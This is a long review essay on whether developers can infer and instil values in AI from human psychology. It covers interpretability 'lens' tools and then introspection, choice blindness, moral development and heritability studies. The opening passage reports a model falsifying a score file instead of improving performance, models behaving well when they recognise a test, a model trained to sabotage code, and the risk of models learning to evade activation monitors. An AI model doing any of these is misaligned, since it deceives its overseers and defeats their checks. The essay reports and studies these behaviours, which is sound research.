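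This is a problem for Belrose and Pope's case, which relies heavily on repeated experiments. If an AI behaves well partly because it recognises an experiment, repeating the experiment will not show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. But researchers discovered this by reading and changing the model's activations, which is the kind of access Belrose and Pope had in mind. A psychologist could not have removed a volunteer's suspicion that he was in a study.

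In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but altered the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. Researchers also examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. The lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's answer to an ordinary request looked unremarkable.

The same research led Anthropic to a new training method. It trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, without training it on the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding patterns largely undid the improvement. This may be the most encouraging result for a developer who wants an AI to be honest when nobody is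 checking, because the training changed the model's behavior and the experiment gave some evidence of why.

It is less certain how much she can rely on such tools. Most of these results come from Anthropic's studies of its own models, though in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of them on a model whose weights are public. The basic lens finds only concepts that the model can express as a single unit of text, usually a short word, and it shows little of interest in roughly the first third of the network. Nobody knows what determines which concepts appear. Someone also has to interpret the words. When Opus 4.6 decided to alter the scores, the lens showed "realistic", and Anthropic's interpretation that the model wanted the false figures to look plausible is a reasonable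 guess.

The lens may miss habits. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of the model that the lens reads. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using knowledge of the language from outside that part. The lens might also miss a well-practised habit of flattering people, just as a person who flatters out of habit may never have the word "flattery" in mind.

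Other researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Evans told Qureshi that these descriptions can reveal information a model is hiding, but can also be made up. He thinks they may show when a planted trigger has set off malicious behaviour, but is less hopeful that they can find a trigger before it is set off. He also expects these tools to be hard for models to evade, because training doesn't currently reward models for having activations that look innocent. A developer could easily lose this advantage by training a model until "manipulation" no longer appeared in the descriptions. The model might have learned to stop manipulating people, or it might have learned only to keep the word out of the descriptions.

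The reasoning that many models write out before answering is an easier source of evidence. In his interview with Qureshi, Evans said that this reasoning is useful for detecting misalignment in current models, but that it does not always reveal misalignment and that its future reliability is unclear.

### Which way to turn the dial

Even if all these problems were solved and a developer could easily read an AI's values, she would still need to decide what those values should be. Belrose and Pope's algorithm can work out how to change every weight to produce a certain behaviour, but somebody has to choose that behaviour. If the developer finds a direction for honesty, she still has to decide whether the AI may tell white lies, which Anthropic rules out but many kind people defend.

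The five moral concerns present the same difficulty on a larger scale. People who give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be more conservative, so a developer who turned those concerns up or down would be taking sides in politics. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models had different moral structures after post-training, and no measurement of their activations could show which was best. Evans makes the related point that companies want an AI to be good in a quite particular way, both ethical and responsive to what different users want, while there are many ways for it to be bad.

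Knowledge of people affects what researchers can see inside an AI. Yu and colleagues found five moral concerns because psychologists had already proposed them. The lens describes a model's activations in words that people invented for their own purposes, but an AI might have a concern we have no word for.

Studying the AI makes some knowledge of human minds less necessary. Byrnes observes that the scores developers train on capture the preferences of adults and have little to do with the inborn drives behind them. A developer who can check the result directly may never need to know how Maya's brain turned Leo's smile into friendship. But she still needs to know what people like Maya value, which is hard to infer from what they do and say, and whether they are right to value it. With perfect instruments, she could confirm that one of Rini's robots sincerely believes in protecting sofas as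 we protect babies, but she would recognise this as a mistake only because she already knew that babies matter more.

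## How well people know why they choose and judge

A developer can ask people what they value and ask raters why they preferred one answer to another. How much she learns depends on how well people know their own reasons. Psychologists have tested this for half a century, often by secretly changing something that affects a person's choice and then asking them to explain why they made it.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the most famous of these tests. The researchers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly all of them said no.

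In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, learning such a pair doubled the share of students who gave the answer it hinted at (here, Tide), from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mother uses it. People can also get cause and effect backwards. Students who saw a teacher behave coldly found his accent more irritating than students who saw him behave warmly, but they insisted the accent had made them dislike him.

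Some people say that something affected their judgment when it didn't. While one group of students watched a documentary, someone ran a power saw in the hall outside. Afterwards, 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had made no detectable difference.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that someone who explains her choice is judging what would be a plausible reason for it, not looking into her own mind, even if she feels that she is. She bases this judgment on theories she shares with most people around her. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking a stocking, but its place on a table is not. Whether her explanation is right therefore depends on whether the real cause is one that people would expect.

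If this is correct, an outsider with the same theories should be able to explain her choice as well as she can. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other participants guessed, without seeing a file, how each fact would affect them.

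For the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports of what had influenced their ratings correlated 0.94 with the real effects. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. The readers' correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. The outsiders did about as badly on these, and their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports on all four ratings.

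This is good evidence that people sometimes rely on a general theory when they seem to be describing themselves. But the correlations compare group averages, which could hide a few readers who knew exactly what had swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that the comparison with outsiders was confounded. A reader who remembers what swayed her will give the same answer as a stranger who guesses well.

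A more recent objection is that the stocking experiment tests the wrong kind of knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of making a decision with the causes of that process. A shopper might correctly report comparing the pairs and picking the last one because it seemed the sheerest, without knowing why it seemed so. This is a fair defence of the shopper, but it is less help to a developer who wants to reproduce someone's good judgement in an AI, because the developer also needs to know what made one option seem better.

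### Explaining a choice you did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to catch individual people giving a false explanation for a choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their first experiment, in which participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one.

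In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned back to the first page, a slip of paper bearing some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

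Participants read three of their answers aloud and explained them, but two of the three had been reversed. They corrected about 47% of the reversals, including the few they claimed only afterwards to have noticed. Most participants (69%) missed at least one. Three judges read the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their own view. Even when participants had chosen a rating at either end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than the others.

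In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants gave their opinions on 12 issues that divided the left from the right, and the experimenter covered their answers with a forged set that favoured the other side. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. One in ten switched from firmly intending to vote for one side to firmly intending to vote for the other, and another 19% went from a firm intention to undecided.

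Later studies suggest that political loyalties are often harder to shift. In Argentina, participants in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* detected 40% of the alterations, and nobody who had named a presidential candidate changed their mind. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that Americans corrected 12% of the alterations in one experiment and 41% in another. The study suggests that the trick was more believable in the first experiment, which used paper. An altered answer is easier to blame on a malfunction when the questionnaire is on a computer.

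*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that forgetting alone does not explain these results. Participants may also be making a sensible inference, since people who find an answer in their own handwriting are normally right to assume that they meant it. Many people can also see both sides of a question like surveillance, so participants may already have taken seriously the reasons they gave for the reversed answer. In the Swedish election study, about half of the people who kept their voting intention referred to their ideology or to how they had voted before. They had a stable idea of which political side they were on, even if they had lost track of their views on specific issues such as petrol taxes.

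Choice blindness shows that people can explain an answer sincerely and fluently without remembering why they gave it, though it does not show that they have no real opinions. When a rater writes down why she preferred one of an AI's answers, she may be reporting her reasons or making up plausible ones on the spot, and the developer can't tell which from her explanation.

### What people know about choosing a home

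Experiments with card tricks and identical stockings are designed to expose mistakes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of how well people understand a more ordinary kind of choice, in which they weigh several features of two options. Of the 1,144 participants, all in the United States, 723 made choices and the other 421 each tried to work out how one of those people had chosen.

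The participants who made choices each made 100. In two of the studies they chose between two homes to rent, and in the third between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the film study, participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked, so their choices had a small real consequence. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it later.

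To check the descriptions, Morris and colleagues had to estimate how people had really chosen. In the standard model, an option is worth

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is how well the option does on one attribute and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose that Ana gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.2 and everything else 0. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth 0.6 to her. One that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.74, so she takes the second. The researchers ran this calculation backwards, much as inverse reinforcement learning does, to find the weights that best fitted each person's 100 choices.

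Only 40% of people chose this way. The others used shortcuts, which the researchers also modelled. Some people judged by a single attribute, some gave equal weight to every attribute they cared about, and some noticed only which home was better on each attribute, not by how much. Early studies of such choices assumed that everyone did the full calculation, which probably made people seem less self-aware than they were.

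After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers then calculated, for each person, the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The averages were high:

| Choice | Everyone who chose | Without people who used a single attribute | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
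| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

People who used a single attribute raise the averages because their choices are easy to describe. If Ana had chosen only by size, her fitted weights would be 1 for size and 0 for the other eight attributes, and she could get a perfect correlation by reporting that only size had mattered. Such people made up about half of the sample in the studies of homes, but only 15% in the study of films. As the table shows, excluding them lowers the averages only a little.

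The high averages also don't come only from people knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most important attributes, the average correlation was still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but only 0.42 for films.

People were less accurate about their shortcuts. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% of people correctly reported which combination of shortcuts, if any, they had used. In the study of films, 47% did. Someone who guessed would be right about 17% of the time.

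Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and estimated that participant's weights. The observers were less accurate than the participants themselves, even though only the observers received a bonus for accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. By that standard, the participants were aware of their weights.

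They therefore had privileged access, though it is less certain that they got this knowledge by introspection. Ana may instead have inferred that size mattered most to her from knowing that she has always hated small flats. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation, but accept that it remains possible. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers were no more accurate about people who resembled them demographically.

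These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32. The experts' predictions about the shortcuts were much more accurate. They expected 36% of people to describe theirs correctly. Experts can evidently be too sceptical about self-knowledge as well as too trusting of it.

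People varied widely around these averages. Some were almost perfectly accurate and others were worse than chance. Morris and colleagues could not reliably tell them apart with any of the tests and questionnaires they tried, including one that asked people how much insight they had into themselves. A developer who wanted raters with good self-knowledge therefore could not reliably find them by asking people how well they knew themselves.

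The task also made self-knowledge easier than it often is. The table listed nine attributes people might have cared about, and the questions afterwards covered the same nine. If Ana also slightly preferred whichever home was on the right, the questions would not have revealed it. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less aware of attributes that are not spelled out, and they warn that people may not want to know, or admit, how social biases affect their choices. Even so, the method gives researchers a way to measure self-knowledge, and some have since applied it to language models.

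### When people cannot say why something is wrong

Moral judgements are harder to study in this way, because the reasons for them can seldom be set out in a table. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that reasoning usually doesn't produce them. According to his social intuitionist model, a feeling that something is right or wrong comes to mind without any conscious steps, and the person then looks for reasons to support it. Those reasons may still influence other people by changing their intuitions, which is the social part of the model.

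Haidt's best-known evidence came from a study in which he and two colleagues interviewed only 30 people, and which they never published in a journal. They told participants stories in which people broke a taboo but hurt nobody. In one, a brother and sister at college decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes a comparison story about a man who must steal to save someone he loves, which the researchers expected people to reason about calmly. The researchers also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked participants to drink it, and asked them to sign away their souls.

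Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) recount in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that only 20% of participants said at first that what the siblings did was all right. An interviewer then argued against the others' reasons. If they mentioned birth defects, for example, he could remind them of the contraception. By the end, 32% thought it was all right. Many of those who still disapproved said they couldn't explain why, but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

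In a later experiment, Haidt gave some participants a second task that took up part of their attention. *lecture 03 handout*, from a course on moral psychology, quotes his report that these participants were dumbfounded more often but judged the stories just as the others did. He would expect this if people reason mainly to defend a judgement they have already made.

Royzman and colleagues think that most of these people had reasons all along. Their participants tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed, and anyone who doubts that claim has a good reason to disapprove. But if an interviewer keeps insisting that nobody was harmed, a polite participant will probably stop mentioning harm, even though she still believes there was some. Other people think that sex between siblings is wrong whatever its consequences. They might say "it's just wrong",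 which sounds like having no reason but may be a statement of principle. People can also object to the risk the siblings took, just as they object to drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely.

The 68% figure counts everyone who kept disapproving as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues got participants to show all the usual signs of being dumbfounded, which the participants later took back. When the researchers also accounted for what participants believed about harm and which principles they accepted, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero. According to the same course handout, only 14 people had no supporting reason, and three of them disapproved.

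McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, report that an earlier team led by McHugh replicated the original interviews and still found dumbfounding, though perhaps less often than Haidt's study suggested. They also argue that Royzman's method wrongly excludes many people who really are dumbfounded. They calculate that its false exclusion rate was 50%, compared with less than 10% for their own method. Their more recent studies count people as dumbfounded only if they choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", which avoids having to interpret "it's just wrong".

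*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers a simple explanation for the cases that remain. People learn that incest is wrong by seeing others react with disgust and change the subject, so they get a lot of practice condemning it and almost none explaining why. If this is right, dumbfounding reveals more about how people learn taboos than about moral judgement in general. People argue much more often about lying or breaking promises, and probably have more to say about why these are wrong.

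The two sides disagree both about whether people have reasons for their judgements and about whether those reasons cause the judgements. Royzman's participants readily endorsed reasons the researchers offered. But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would probably also have endorsed "it was the sheerest pair", though that wasn't why they preferred the pair on the right. A woman who disapproves of the siblings may sincerely believe they will regret what they did, but she may have disapproved before she thought of that. Dumbfounding doesn't settle the matter either, since a person who can't explain her judgement may have made it for a reason she has difficulty putting into words.

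Hall and colleagues think choice blindness is a problem for Haidt as well. If moral opinions rested on strong gut feelings, people who read out the opposite of their own view should have felt that something was wrong, but about half the time they noticed nothing. Hall and colleagues suggest that argument may play a larger part in moral judgement than theories based on feeling allow. But their participants judged public policies and general principles, which probably provoke weaker feelings than incest does.

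A dumbfounded person says she doesn't know why she disapproves, rather than confabulating a reason, and she may be right. Someone who immediately gives a convincing argument might understand her own judgement less well. A developer who asks people about their moral views should therefore let them say "I don't know", and should not assume that the most articulate answers are the most reliable.

### The sceptics' first premise after these experiments

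When people choose between options with clearly described features, many of them know which features mattered and roughly how much. A description like Ana's also helps to predict which of two unfamiliar homes she will choose, as a useful model should. The sceptics' premise that people lack reliable models of their own motivation and morality is therefore too strong as a general claim about motivation. If a developer asks raters how far an answer's accuracy, clarity and tone affected their choice, she has some reason to take their replies seriously, although nobody in these studies was rating an AI.

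The premise that we understand our own minds poorly is much stronger for influences that people would not expect. A rater may prefer whichever answer she read last and sincerely deny it. The developer can detect this without the rater's insight by showing the same two answers to other raters in a different order and seeing whether their preferences change. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position on shoppers' choice of stockings in much the same way.

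People can also be wrong about how they would behave in a situation that calls for kindness. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who staged emergencies such as an apparent epileptic seizure in the next room. The more people who could hear it, the less likely any one of them was to help. Participants persistently denied that the presence of others had affected them. Other people who were told about the experiments predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behavior. They may have been sincere about how much they cared, but they did not know when their concern would lead them to act.

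A developer who wants to learn about honesty from an honest person has the same problem. If the shop assistant who returned the extra banknote says he was thinking of the customer and not of the camera, he may well be right, because he is describing what he weighed in a simple choice. He is less likely to know why the customer's loss mattered to him, or whether it would have mattered in an empty shop with the camera off. The developer most needs to know these two things if she wants an AI to be honest when nobody is checking, and his word is weak evidence about either.

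## What is known about how people become moral

The shop assistant may not know why he cares about his customers, but psychologists can look for the answer without asking him, by studying how children grow up. A developer needs to learn from their theories how to produce a good agent. But a theory can accurately describe how moral people talk, or predict which children will turn out well, without helping her do that.

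### Should Heinz steal the drug?

The best-known theory is Lawrence Kohlberg's, which began with interviews of 72 boys in Chicago in the 1950s. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the interviews. The interviewer tells a story about a woman dying of cancer. A druggist has a medicine that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price. The druggist won't wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the medicine.

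Kohlberg was not really interested in whether a boy approved of the theft. He scored the boy's reasons, which he sorted into six stages:

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorities allow it | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2 | It serves your interests or is a fair deal | His wife might return the favour |
| 3 | It comes from good motives towards people close to you | He loved her, and the druggist was greedy |
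| 4 | It keeps society in order | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos |
| 5 | It respects rights that any good society would protect | Her life matters more than his property |
| 6 | Everyone could accept it, whichever position they were in | The druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both say that the theft was against the law, but only the adult can explain why a society needs laws. Scorers therefore have to interpret what people say, and Kohlberg checked that independent judges gave the same interviews similar scores. The published scoring system, *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987), has three equivalent forms.

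Kohlberg believed that everyone goes through the stages of moral reasoning in order, but in early follow-up studies some teenagers seemed to skip a stage or go backwards. He then rewrote the scoring manual and some of the definitions. When he applied the new manual to 51 boys followed for 20 years, none had skipped a stage and about 6% had gone backwards. This looks a little like changing the test to fit the theory, although he had developed the manual on seven other boys. He also stopped scoring stage 6, because hardly anyone reasoned that way consistently. Across nine dilemmas, people reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time.

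Kohlberg thought that children work out the stages for themselves when they meet an objection they can't answer, rather than getting them from their genes or from direct teaching. He would presumably advise a developer to expose an AI to arguments slightly better than its own. She could try this, but it is advice about producing good arguments.

When the psychologist James Rest showed adolescents arguments from different stages of moral reasoning, they preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Raters who did the same would reward an AI for sounding principled, so anyone using raters to judge an AI's moral reasoning would have to choose them carefully.

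Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that he had derived his stages only from males. She argued that women tend to think about morality in terms of care and relationships, which his scoring system places at stage 3, while men tend to appeal to the rights and rules of the higher stages. Jaffee and Hyde (2000) pooled the available studies and found that the difference was small, with women using care reasoning more than men by about 0.28 standard deviations. Gilligan may still be right that moral thought develops along more than one line. An AI trained to reach the highest stage might reason well about justice but fail to notice that somebody was upset.

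Elliot Turiel argued that Kohlberg had confused morality with social convention, and that children can tell them apart well before they reach the later stages. A four-year-old will probably say that she could wear pyjamas to nursery if the teacher allowed it, but that she couldn't hit someone even with the teacher's permission. So even small children don't think hitting is wrong only because an authority forbids it. Turiel's work suggests that it would be useful to test whether an AI still objects to harming someone when its instructions permit it, but it gives less guidance on how to build an AI that passes.

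### From good reasons to good conduct

Someone can give a stage 5 answer to Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma and still cheat on their taxes. According to Crain, the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and found that moral reasoning and conduct were related overall, though not in every study. In 10 of the 15 delinquency studies he selected, delinquent teenagers reasoned at a lower stage than others.

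Villegas and Vargas-Trujillo (2015) combined studies of many kinds of behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.20 between moral reasoning and conduct. Differences in reasoning therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in conduct (0.20² = 0.04), although psychologists often call a correlation of this size moderate. Roughly 56% of people in the better half at moral reasoning would also be in the better half for conduct, compared with 50% of people picked at random.

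Blasi suspected that the missing factor was the wish to live up to one's own judgements. Later psychologists have studied something similar called moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of who she is. In *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour across 111 studies, and concluded that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological constructs.

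The weakest results came from studies that used indirect measures or tried to bring people's moral identity to mind before observing their behaviour. That should worry AI developers, because the second method is closer to what they would do to shape an AI's values. Most of the other studies show only that people who care about being moral behave somewhat better, not that making someone care more would improve their behaviour.

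### What babies prefer

Yudkowsky thinks upbringing relies on inherited machinery, and moral preferences that children have before anyone teaches them would be evidence of it. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference in babies. They showed the babies a wooden shape with eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it down from above. When the babies then chose between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

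*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, using a standard procedure in 37 laboratories. Of the 1,018 babies tested, the analysis included 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49% of those who saw the climbing scene chose the helper, as you would expect from random choice. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

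This replication did not test experiments that used other scenes, such as a puppet helping another to open a box. But the hill experiment was the most famous evidence that babies judge others by how they treat third parties, and it can no longer support that claim. Even a clear result would not have shown that babies who like helpers are helpful themselves, because a selfish baby would also benefit from staying close to helpful people.

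### How much of the difference is upbringing?

Parents give their children both genes and a home, so when kind parents have a kind child, it is hard to tell how much either influence contributed. Studying twins helps researchers separate the two. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, the usual explanation is that genes affect it.

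Let r_I be the correlation between identical twins and r_F the correlation between fraternal twins. The simplest version of the method then divides the differences between people into three parts:

- heritability, the part due to genetic differences: 2(r_I − r_F)
- shared environment, the part due to whatever makes children in the same family alike: 2r_F − r_I
- everything else, including measurement error: 1 − r_I

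Suppose the correlation for kindness is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.4, shared environment 0.2 and everything else 0.4.

Knafo and Plomin (2006) used twins to study parents' ratings of their children's kindness and helpfulness. Rhee and Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour, such as aggression and crime. Polderman and colleagues (2015) averaged the results for 17,804 traits, from blood pressure to social values.

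| Trait | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness and helpfulness at age 2 (Knafo and Plomin) | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Kindness and helpfulness at age 7 (Knafo and Plomin) | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Antisocial behaviour (Rhee and Waldman) | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| All traits (Polderman and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The heritability of political values is about 0.40. Here too the family's influence seems to fade with age. Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that family influence explained much of the variation in teenagers' political attitudes, and that genetic differences began to matter only at the age when many people leave home. This fits Byrnes's suspicion that parents shape a child's behaviour mainly while the child lives with them.

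Adoption also separates genes from upbringing. Mednick, Gabrielli and Hutchings (1984) looked up the criminal records of adopted Danish men and of their biological and adoptive parents. If no parent had a conviction, 13.5% of the sons had one. The figure was 14.7% if only an adoptive parent had been convicted, 20.0% if only a biological parent had, and 24.5% if at least one of each had. The link with biological parents held for theft and other property crimes but not for violence.

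These figures show that children do not all respond to their families in the same way, and that ordinary differences between homes explain less than most parents imagine. A heritability of 0.4 describes differences between people in a particular population, so it can change when their circumstances do. It does not mean, as people often assume, that genes make up 40% of anyone's kindness. For example, heritability is low for the number of legs people have, even though genes are why we have legs, because most people with fewer than two have lost one through an accident or illness.

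A small figure for shared environment also doesn't show that upbringing is unimportant. Parents who treat two children differently, or whose children react differently to the same treatment, may affect both a great deal without making them more alike. *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* includes a related point from Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies. If strictness made some children kinder and others more resentful, depending on their genes, identical twins in a strict home would react alike and fraternal twins often wouldn't. The standard method would count the effect as heritability, although it would disappear if the parents were not strict.

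Nor can twin studies answer Yudkowsky's point about the lever, because every child in them had a human brain.

### Do heritable values refute shard theory?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used this research against shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He accuses Turner and Pope of reviving the idea that the mind is nearly a blank slate, where genes supply a few crude rewards and people learn almost everything else. He lists dozens of values that are partly heritable, including moral intuitions, religious belief and attitudes to dishonesty. The influence of genes often grows as children get older, as it does for kindness between the ages of two and seven. Miller argues that it should shrink if genes set up a simple reward system before birth and experience then took over.

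Miller also disputes Turner and Pope's argument that genes cannot directly wire a person to fear death. He thinks the same reasoning would imply that genes cannot build a spine or a heart, since they have no access to the finished structure. Yet genes reliably build both, because natural selection keeps the genes that produce better ones.

Pope was surprised by the criticism and said his own rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. In his view, shard theory is about how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much. People can inherit different rewards, as foxes evidently do, since people have bred tame ones. Those rewards continue to act throughout life, so their influence can grow. Pope compares this to an AI trained by rewards, which behaves randomly at first and increasingly reflects its reward function during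 training. A commenter on Miller's post added that the rewards themselves change as the body matures, most obviously at puberty.

Turner used mathematics as an example. Mathematical ability is heritable, but our ancestors did no algebra, so genes are unlikely to specify circuits for algebra. They more likely affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. Something similar could be true of a person's politics or honesty.

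This reply seems right. A heritability figure does not reveal the mechanism behind it, and a theory built on learning can accommodate a good deal of inheritance. Miller's comparison with the heart also does not address part of the argument, which is about how inborn circuits could find a concept that each brain stores in a different place. But if shard theory is compatible with almost any heritability short of the extremes, these data cannot support it either. The reply also implies that a developer needs to know about the inherited settings. One sympathetic reader asked how far she could get those settings wrong and still produce an agent that broadly shared human values, and nobody has an answer.

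### When the same home produces a different result

Psychopathy shows how much such settings can matter. It is a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually assess it in adults with a 20-item checklist, based on an interview and the person's records. Researchers avoid the label for children and refer instead to callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings.

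A callous child often has brothers and sisters who are not callous. Viding and colleagues (2005) studied teachers' ratings of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. Among callous children with serious behaviour problems, genetic differences explained about 81% of what set them apart from other children, and shared environment explained almost nothing. Among children with similar problems who were not callous, genes explained only about 30%, and shared environment about as much. Similar behaviour problems may therefore have quite different causes in different children.

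Parenting may still matter. Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children, most of whom had little contact with their biological mothers. If the biological mother had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, the child tended to be more callous at 27 months. But this inherited risk had much less effect if the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. Genes and upbringing seem to interact here, and such interactions make twin studies hard to interpret.

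The causes in the brain are less clear. A popular theory is that people with psychopathic traits respond weakly to other people's fear and distress, so hurting someone never becomes unpleasant for them as it does for most children. This would fit Byrnes's account of compassion well. But brain-imaging studies have produced inconsistent results, and no single gene or brain region explains psychopathy.

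Psychopathy also doesn't seem to be mainly a lack of moral knowledge. A 1995 experiment by James Blair suggested that psychopathic offenders could not distinguish moral rules from conventions, which the small children in Turiel's studies could do. But those offenders may have called every offence serious to impress the staff. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed this incentive by telling 109 prisoners how many acts on a list were wrong only by convention and asking which ones they were. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

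Children with callous-unemotional traits are probably the best human evidence for Yudkowsky's argument about the lever. They have human brains, human bodies and often loving parents, and they learn what other people consider wrong. Whatever makes them different is small compared with the gap between a child and a language model, yet it makes ordinary upbringing work much less well.

### What happens when someone changes the upbringing

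The theories and correlations so far do not show whether anyone can make a person more moral on purpose. The closest thing to a test is a trial that changes the upbringing or education of some children but not others.

In an early study, Turiel found that children's moral reasoning changed only slightly when they listened to adults' moral judgements. Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt got better results by having children debate. Once a week for 12 weeks, he gave a class of eleven- and twelve-year-olds a dilemma to argue about, and he supported arguments one of Kohlberg's stages above those most of the children used. More than half the class moved up a full stage. Later attempts, some of them longer, usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, though still more than in classes without such discussions.

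*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test, a measure of moral judgement in which people rate and rank considerations that bear on a dilemma. Discussions of dilemmas and programmes of personal development raised scores modestly, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Because moral judgement is only weakly linked to conduct, a gain of that size might hardly change how someone behaves.

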